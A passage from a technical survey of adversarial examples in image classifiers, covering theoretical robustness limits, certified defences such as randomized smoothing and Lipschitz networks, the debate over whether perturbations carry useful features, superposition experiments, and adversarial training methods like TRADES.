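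Gilmer and colleagues found that the limit does not yet constrain classifiers on MNIST. Digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors can be placed farther from most digits. The researchers constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of digits, and the average ℓ2 distance from a digit to the nearest error was 6.59. For an ordinary network with 0.7% errors, the average was 1.3. A digit classifier could therefore become several times more robust without becoming more accurate.

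### Images scattered through a cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a result for a setting closer to images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, every possible image is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Their theorem concerns any class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. For a random image from that class, the probability that it is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 budget of ε is at least

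1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest density of the class in the cube, scaled so that a uniform distribution has density 1. The proof uses the same geometric fact as the proof for the sphere. In high dimensions, almost every point of the cube is close to any region that fills half of it.

If a class is distributed evenly, U = 1, and the formula gives 99.97% at ε = 1. No classifier could do better, however it is trained. An ℓ2 change of 1, spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, alters each by about two-thirds of a brightness step.

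But an evenly scattered class consists of random static. A class that restricts each pixel value to half of its range still looks like static, yet its density is 2 to the power of 150,528, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 129, or 85 brightness steps per pixel value. Photographs are far more concentrated because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and their density may be infinite if they lie on a thin surface inside the cube. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening such a surface with a little random noise before applying the theorem. This makes the density finite but still enormous, so the guarantee is weak.

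The theorem is even weaker for the ℓ∞ budgets that most experiments use. At 4/255, the formula gives a negative value even for random static. Shafahi and colleagues give a tighter version for classes that occupy a small share of the cube, but they also show that the ℓ∞ limit cannot be improved much in general, since some regions of the cube nearly reach it.

Their other theorem supports Tanay and Griffin on the number of pixels. If each pixel of an MNIST digit is replaced with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, the ℓ2 perturbation that suffices against every possible classifier exactly doubles. The ℓ2 norm of the image also doubles, so robust classification is no harder than before. Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 images, which have almost the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, even after adversarial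 training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, which lowers U. That is plausible, but the comparison can't show whether the cause is a limit set by the images or a shortcoming of the training.

The theorem would also not apply to a classifier that answered "don't know" for most of the cube, but then an attacker could push ordinary images into that region. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title is ill-posed, because every task has some limit on robustness, which depends on the images, the norm and the attacker's budget. They acknowledge that nobody knows the distribution of real images well enough to calculate this limit.

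### How much data robustness needs

Even if a robust classifier exists, finding it may take more examples than finding an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The model has two classes, with typical images θ and −θ, and every example is the typical image of its class plus random noise. Each image has n pixel values. The entries of θ are about 1 in size, and the noise in each pixel value has a standard deviation σ proportional to n^(1/4), so the noise is much larger than the entries of θ.

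A learner can use a single example from the first class as its weights. On a new image, the signal adds up to about n, because n small agreements all count in the same direction. The noise is large but has random signs, so it contributes only about σ²√n. If σ is a multiple of n^(1/4), this contribution is also proportional to n. When that multiple is small enough, the signal exceeds the noise, and one example is enough for high clean accuracy.

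However, an attacker benefits from the noise in the weights. Moving every pixel value by ε against its weight lowers the score by roughly εσn, which soon exceeds n. Averaging m examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √m, so the damage falls to about εσn/√m. Keeping it below n requires at least about ε²σ² examples, which is proportional to ε²√n. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better in this model, even though one example is enough for clean accuracy however large n is.

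This result depends on the type of data. In a second model, whose inputs are all +1 or −1 and so resemble the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST, Schmidt and colleagues showed that rounding each perturbed value back to the nearer of the two removes the need for extra training data. Gilmer and colleagues found that the same network with squared units that was perfect with unlimited data had adversarial examples when trained on a million points, which they considered consistent with the need for more data.

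### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made a stronger claim in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They described a task in which no amount of data would help, because the most accurate classifier is necessarily fragile. The label is +1 or −1, and one input equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the other n inputs is the label times a tiny number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

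A single weak input is nearly useless for predicting the label, but if η = 3/√n, the sign of the weak inputs' average matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can shift the mean of every weak input from η times the label to −η times the label. The sign of the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. For n = 150,528, this budget is only 0.015, while the noise in each input has a standard deviation of 1.

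Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this task a classifier with clean accuracy of 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), where p is how often the strong input is right. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. One that uses only the strong input has 95% clean and robust accuracy. Like shortcuts, the weak inputs help on ordinary data and fail under attack, but in this task the information they provide is as genuine as any other.

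In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, identical inputs can have different labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that image classes don't overlap in this way. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are about 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, or 54 brightness steps, while attacks are usually limited to 8 steps.

If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to any change smaller than r. It only has to assign each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An image changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

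This reply refutes the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict on images like these, provided that the gap between classes also holds for images nobody has collected. But the classifier in the proof requires every possible image of each class, while a real one has to learn from a sample. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy seen in practice to current training methods. Schmidt and colleagues' model suggests that too little data could also cause it.

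### A guarantee from noisy votes

Certification is a proof that, for one classifier and one image, no perturbation within some distance changes the answer, whereas arguments about limits apply to every classifier. The direct method is to write the network and the allowed perturbations as constraints and have a solver search for a perturbation that changes the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that solving this exactly is NP-complete for standard networks, so the time needed can become impractical as networks get larger.

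Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee now in general use. Given any classifier f, the smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the noisy image, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label. Suppose that under this noise f returns label A with probability p_A and the runner-up B with probability p_B.

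1. Shift the image by a perturbation δ. The cloud of noisy copies shifts too, but if δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily.
2. Consider the worst case. Among all classifiers that answer A with probability p_A on the original cloud, the one that loses most from the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the side the cloud is leaving. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics about telling two distributions apart.
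3. For a flat boundary, the calculation involves only one dimension. After the shift, the probability of A is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).
4. By the same reasoning, the probability of B is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ).
5. A stays ahead as long as the first quantity is larger than the second, which means as long as

‖δ‖₂ < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64, so no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.64 can change the smoothed classifier's prediction.

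But if all 150,528 pixel values change equally, that radius allows each to change by only 0.64/√150,528 ≈ 0.00165, or about 0.4 brightness steps. Covering every perturbation of up to 4/255 per pixel value would require a radius of 6.1. Adding more noise increases the radius if the probabilities stay the same, but it also hides the object, which lowers p_A.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample of votes and uses a lower bound. With 100,000 votes, all for A, and a 0.1% risk of error, the bound is 0.99993. This limits the radius to about 1.9 for σ = 0.5, even if f never errs on the image. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and greater confidence requires more computation, as Brau and colleagues note.

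An ordinary network classifies very noisy images poorly, so researchers now usually remove the noise first. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images. The proof still holds because the denoiser counts as part of f. But the denoiser can estimate the noise wrongly and output a distorted image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a way to train the classifier to handle these distortions. On MNIST, this raised certified accuracy, the share of test images labeled correctly with a guarantee at a given radius, from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25.

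### Guarantees built into the network

The other main approach limits how fast the scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. Moving the scores by a distance d can narrow the gap between the top two by at most √2 · d, when one falls and the other rises by equal amounts. So if the highest score leads by M, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of M/(√2 · L). For a lead of 0.5 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.35. Brau and colleagues stress that this method takes little computation, since it runs the network once instead of thousands of times. The guarantee is also certain.

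Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid limit on L, but usually one too high to be useful. If each of 20 layers could double a difference, the limit would be about a million, and the certified radius would be close to zero. Designers therefore build layers with a constant of 1, often from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. They also have to train for a large lead, since even with L = 1 a small lead gives only a small certified radius. The attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

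Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to networks with one to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt* and reported the best results of their kind. The table lists them alongside the smoothing result for MNIST. The last column converts each radius into an equal change to every pixel value, assuming 150,528 values for ImageNet.

| Test set and method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Equal change, in brightness steps |
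|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, denoised smoothing | – | 92.0% | 1.25 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 36/255 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% | 108/255 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | 36/255 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 | 0.66 |

The two ImageNet rows come from separate networks, and the one trained for the larger radius has 16 percentage points lower clean accuracy. Both are far below the 88.6% of BEiT, an ordinary classifier that *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses as its starting point. So even if accuracy and robustness need not conflict in principle, methods with guarantees still lose a lot of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adding computer-generated training images raised one LipNeXt network's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%.

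Smoothing does much better on ImageNet if a small risk of error is acceptable. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, had already reported 71% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, more than three times the radius at which LipNeXt reaches 41.2%. Such figures are often based on few images because each image needs so many votes. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* uses a sample of 250 ImageNet images, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

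A certificate rules out every attack within its radius, including ones nobody has thought of, which testing cannot do, however many attacks fail. But as Brau and colleagues point out, a classifier that is confidently wrong about an image can still hold a valid certificate for it, and will then give the same wrong answer for every image within the radius. Certified accuracy excludes these cases only because the test images have labels, which new photographs do not have when the classifier is in use. A certificate also does not cover larger changes, even if they look harmless. For example, the slight rotations that Sharif and colleagues tested fall outside all the CIFAR-10 radii in the table.

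## Experiments that test the explanations

Two of the mathematical explanations differ on what an adversarial perturbation contains. In Tanay and Griffin's account, it moves an image in a direction in which photographs hardly vary, so it carries no information about any class. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues described, it alters weak inputs that help predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested which account holds for photographs by checking whether a new network could learn anything from the perturbations alone.

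### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes up and down with the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation δ within the budget for every image:

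average of [minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A useful feature that fails the robust condition is called non-robust. One example is the average of the weak inputs in Tsipras and colleagues' task.

The definition also covers cases it probably should not. The tilted classifier that adds ten times an always-zero input to a perfect one is useful and non-robust, although the extra input predicts nothing. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, rejects the definition because every robust feature has a non-robust twin that agrees with it on all the data. The experiment is more discriminating than the definition:

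1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Give each training image a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every image of one class to the same other class.
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the network answer with the target class. For CIFAR-10 the ℓ2 budget was 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness steps per pixel value if all change equally.
4. Relabel the perturbed image with its target class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled.
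5. Train a new network on these images only.
6. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

If perturbations only exploited directions in which real images never vary, the new network would learn to rely on those directions, which would not help it classify the test images. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

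| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result for fixed targets is lower but is stronger evidence. If the rule relabels cats as dogs, every training image that looks like a cat has the label "dog", so a network that learned from what people see would call the cats in the test set dogs and get nearly every test image wrong. To reach 43.7%, the network must have used something in the perturbations that also occurs in unaltered photographs of the target class.

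Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing such patterns. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, adjusted an unrelated image until the network's last internal layer responded to both in the same way. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a classifier with some robust accuracy. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, the resulting classifier had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

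The same idea could explain attack transfer, because networks trained on similar photographs would pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images.

### Leaks and bugs

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced replies by other researchers, which the online journal *Distill* published with the original team's answers. One concern was that a perturbation towards "dog" might add a faint trace of a dog's visible features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy obtained with random targets. This weakens the random-target result considerably.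 It is less of a problem with fixed targets, because any faint trace of the right class appears alongside a plainly visible object that favours the wrong one.

Nakkiran showed that some perturbations contain no learnable pattern. He trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, along with ten others that differed only in their random starting values. At each step, his attack lowered the sum of the attacked network's loss for the target class and the ten other networks' average loss for the correct class. The perturbation therefore had to fool the attacked network while the others still classified the image correctly. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, relabelling each class as the next one in the list.

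| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Retrained network gives the correct class | Retrained network gives the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

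The last column shows how often the retrained network gave the class that the false labels had taught it for the visible object. With Nakkiran's perturbations, it did so for 71 to 76% of the test images and gave the correct class for less than 3%, so it had learned almost nothing useful from the perturbations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls adversarial examples of this sort, which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights, "adversarial bugs".

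Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from useful patterns, and their original paper does say so. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer to other networks, and that networks trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images, which fits their explanation of why attacks transfer. Both points are fair, but their further claim that networks trained with fixed targets learn the perturbations better than the visible objects seems to depend on the attack. In Nakkiran's table, it holds for ordinary ℓ2 perturbations but not for ℓ∞ ones, where 40.4% of answers matched the visible object and 23.7% matched the perturbation.

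Nakkiran also built a task in which the data contain no fragile patterns. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. The network then changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The fully trained network was probably fragile because fitting the wrong labels forced it to react sharply to tiny differences in the noise.

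When perturbations carry useful patterns, those patterns may be partly familiar to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small details that people also use to recognize things, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. On that view, the network errs by relying too much on a small part of the animal.

### Do the patterns help other kinds of training?

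All these networks learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a pattern is truly useful only if it also helps networks trained in other ways. They tested three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal representations to altered copies of the same image. Masked-image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches of an image, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

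Li and colleagues made one set of images with robust patterns, by matching the internal responses of an adversarially trained network, and another with non-robust patterns, by matching those of an ordinary network. They trained networks on each set, added a simple linear classifier, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across training methods was 0.791 for the robust patterns and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the ratio for the non-robust patterns was 0.645 when networks were trained with labels and 0.141 with diffusion training.

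Li and colleagues conclude from this that the patterns are shortcuts specific to one training method. Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even with the same design. This supports the link between shared patterns and attack transfer, but it also suggests that networks trained by different methods share fewer of the patterns.

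But the word "real" in their title depends on their definition. The patterns still predict the labels of unaltered photographs, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues meant by "useful". The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because a method that has no labels may simply learn what is most visible. That helps with the robust images, which look like the right class, but not with the non-robust images, which mostly look like the unrelated pictures they were made from.

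Li and colleagues raise a more serious problem for the experiment that removed the patterns. They used AutoAttack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, to test classifiers trained on "robust" CIFAR-10 images. In one comparison, the supervised classifier kept 12.4% accuracy. In the tests across training methods, accuracy was 3.5% for supervised training, 2.7% for masked-image modelling and 0.2% for contrastive learning. Changing only the training images therefore gave little protection, although they found that the result varied a lot with how they cropped and altered the images during training.

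### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues studied class regions rather than perturbations. They defined a class region as the set of all images to which a network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample a region, they started from random static and took gradient steps that raised the probability of the class until it passed 0.9, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1.

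They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy. If λ_j is the variance of the samples along the j-th of their main directions, the participation ratio is

(λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours and gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

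For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio of a class region was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the region and about 20 for the photographs. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, gave a similar result with larger images. Its region for a string of random letters had as many dimensions as its region for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise to people.

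To explain why this would make a network fragile, Salvatore and colleagues model the region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube of images. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points in the cube differ by an average squared distance of 1/6 in each dimension. The ellipsoid extends along d of the dimensions, so each of the other D − d contributes its full 1/6. The last term is the distance still left along the ellipsoid's own dimensions if it is too small to reach the image.

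With D = 3,072, a 20-dimensional ellipsoid of reasonable size is at a squared distance of about 509. Salvatore and colleagues report about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. The formula gives only about 11 with their radii, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. A squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 distance of 7.1, but a CIFAR-10 perturbation within the usual 8/255 budget has an ℓ2 norm of at most about 1.7. The model therefore shows why a region comes closer as its dimension grows, but not that it comes close enough for an attack.

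In a comparison of 18 real CIFAR-10 classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions of lower dimension, and random images lay farther from those regions. In the most robust, the regions had a participation ratio (a measure of dimension) of about 250, still far above that of photographs. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions with the fewest dimensions produced recognisable animals. The deer region had a participation ratio of 80 and the horse region 140.

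This correlation does not show that high dimension causes fragility, because adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy through separate effects. The relation is also far from proportional. A network with 43% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, close to that of a network with no robust accuracy.

The measurements may also create part of the correlation. Sampling starts from static, which varies in every dimension. If a region is nearby, the search stops before the image has changed much, so the samples keep the dimensions of the static and the measured dimension can be high. The fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 also affects the comparison. Ordinary networks often exceed it on real images, while robust ones typically give the correct class only 60 to 70%. The samples for a robust network therefore come from a more extreme part of the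 class, which might have fewer dimensions for that reason alone. A better test of cause would be to train networks directly for low-dimensional regions and then measure their robust accuracy.

### Experiments on superposition

Experimenters who build their own network can change the suspected cause. Two groups did this in 2025 to test an explanation based on superposition. A layer of a network produces a list of numbers, and many researchers think that it represents each feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than 20 features, some directions must overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. This arrangement is called superposition, and the unwanted activation is called interference. Interference does little harm as long as only a few features are active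 at once.

A network with three classes and two internal numbers shows how an attack can use interference. The directions for classes 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). The network multiplies each direction by the evidence for its class, adds the results, and scores each class by how far the total points in that class's direction. The right answer is the class with the most evidence.

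- Evidence of 0.4, 0.5 and 0 gives the total (0.4, 0.5). The scores are 0.4, 0.5 and −0.07, and the network correctly answers class 2.
- Raising the evidence for class 3 to 0.1 moves the total to (0.47, 0.43). The scores become 0.47, 0.43 and 0.03, and the network answers class 1.

The evidence for classes 1 and 2 has not changed, and class 2 is still the right answer. The attack worked by altering a feature that should not matter.

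Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used larger versions of this task. Because they could recompute the right answer after every perturbation, they could exclude changes that had altered the true class. When the network had as many internal numbers as classes, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial example. Packing in more classes steadily lowered robust accuracy, here for a perturbation budget of 0.2:

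| Size of the network | 1 class per internal number | 2 classes per internal number | 3 classes per internal number | 4 classes per internal number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 internal numbers | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 internal numbers | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched those calculated from the overlaps between directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Stevinson and colleagues also changed which inputs tended to be active together. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. The transfer rate rose to 98% when strong correlations between inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

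They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final scores. When this layer had 2 numbers, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would shift the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16. So interference in the last layer explains the form of attacks on severely compressed networks, but explains little of it when the layer has one number per class. Strong weight decay, a common form of regularisation, made a network without a narrow layer use fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

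In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition makes a network easier to attack and whether adversarial training reduces superposition. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and tries to reconstruct them. When the features were rarer in the data, the network packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack, though vulnerability dropped when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the packing and roughly halved the average interference between features in the example they examined.

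Nobody can yet count the features in a full-size network, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure for ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features at a time, which should be harder when many features overlap. It rebuilt the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately. Projected gradient descent also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both results fit the hypothesis, but adversarial training changes a network in many ways, and the reconstruction error may reflect changes other than those in superposition.

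### Which explanations compete

Some of these explanations describe different parts of one process. Linearity explains how small changes add up, and Stevinson and colleagues propose that superposition determines which changes matter. Gorton and Lewis also accept the relabelling result, and suggest that a perturbation activates a mixture of interfering but useful features, from which a new network can learn.

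Salvatore and colleagues' work on class regions associates robustness with fewer dimensions in the space of images, while Stevinson and colleagues' work on superposition associates it with more dimensions inside the network. These findings are compatible because a narrow layer can occur together with a high-dimensional class region. For example, a network whose output depends on only two internal numbers leaves thousands of directions in image space unconstrained.

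Boundary tilting and non-robust features are competing explanations of the same change to an image, because a direction in which photographs never vary cannot help predict their labels. But one perturbation can combine both kinds of change. Nakkiran thinks projected gradient descent produces such perturbations, and his results show that an attack can succeed without the part that changes predictive features.

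Researchers disagree about whether fragility lies in the data or in the network. Ilyas and colleagues call a pattern fragile if a change within the budget can reverse it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the network's answer. Both can be right about different patterns. If the budget is large enough to erase a pattern from the image, no internal arrangement will protect it, but a clearly visible feature can still become fragile through interference. To find out how much each cause contributes in photographs, researchers would have to reduce superposition in a full-size network and measure its robust accuracy, and Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing that.

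## Defence trials: which robustness claims survive stronger attacks

Researchers began building defences long before they agreed on why adversarial examples exist. Many of these defences withstood the attacks their designers chose but performed poorly against attacks that other researchers designed specifically for them. Adversarial training is the main exception. Its accuracy under attack has risen considerably since 2017, but even on CIFAR-10 it remains well below accuracy on unmodified images.

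### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, looks for parameters that give a low loss on the worst version of each image that the budget allows:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is the training. Neither has an exact solution for a real network, so the program alternates between them. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, one training step went like this:

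1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run projected gradient descent on the images, taking seven steps of 2/255.
3. Hold the perturbed images fixed and compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the parameters, using the original labels.
4. Change the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, then throw the perturbed images away. They fooled the old parameters, and the next pass needs new ones.

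Changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst, but step 3 ignores this. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, shows that this effect can be ignored if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues offer evidence that the method works anyway, since the loss on adversarial examples kept falling during training.

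For the earlier three-input classifier, with weights (2, −3, 1), input (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and ε = 0.15, the worst perturbed input is (0.35, 0.35, 0.15), which scores −0.2. One update computed at this perturbed input, with a learning rate of 1, changes the weights to about (2.19, −2.81, 1.08) and raises the worst-case score to −0.05. A second update raises it to 0.08, and from then on no perturbation within the budget changes the classification of this input. A single update computed at the original input, as in ordinary training, would have raised the worst-case score only to −0.10.

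This protection reduces accuracy on clean images. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Robustness also requires a larger network, because the decision boundary has to go around a whole box of images instead of a single point. Some of their small networks learned a task with ordinary training but gave the same answer for every image after adversarial training.

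Generating attacks takes up most of the computing time in adversarial training, and using a single sign step reduces it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives results for CIFAR-10 networks trained this way. With perturbations of up to 4/255, accuracy was 61.6% under a strong set of attacks. At 8/255, clean accuracy was 84.9% but accuracy under attack was 0.00%, because the network had learned to resist only the single step used in training. Variants that add random noise before the step scored 36% and 42% under attack at 8/255, but one of these also fell to zero at 10/255.

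### Choosing how much accuracy to give up

A network can be wrong about an adversarial example because it was already wrong about the original, or because the original was too close to a boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a training method, TRADES, on this distinction:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

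Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that have an adversarial example within the budget. TRADES gives each kind of error its own term:

minimise the average of [ J(θ, x, y) + (1/λ) · maximum over δ of D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image. In the second, D measures how far the network's output on the perturbed image differs from its output on the original. This term doesn't use the label, so the network can also be trained with it on unlabelled photographs. D is at its minimum at the original image, where its gradient is zero, so the attack has to start slightly away from that image.

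The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the terms. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255:

| Weight on the second term (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first increase, from 0.1 to 1, raises accuracy under attack by 18 percentage points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Going from 1 to 5 raises accuracy under attack by only 6 more points and lowers clean accuracy by another 5.

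Zhang and colleagues also compared TRADES with Mądry and colleagues' method on a larger network. With a weight of 6, TRADES had 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the older method. Clean error rose from 12.7% to 15.1%, while boundary error fell from 40.3% to 28.3%. With a weight of 1, TRADES was slightly better on both accuracy measures, at 88.6% and 49.1%, so some of its advantage came from better training and did not reduce clean accuracy.

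### More images and larger networks

Schmidt and colleagues' model suggested that robustness needs more data than accuracy does, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Researchers now add millions more, made by generative models trained to imitate the originals.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much the extra images and larger networks help. They used the TRADES loss to train networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the results:

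loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E depend on image quality, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured with FID, a score that compares generated images with real ones and is zero for a perfect match.

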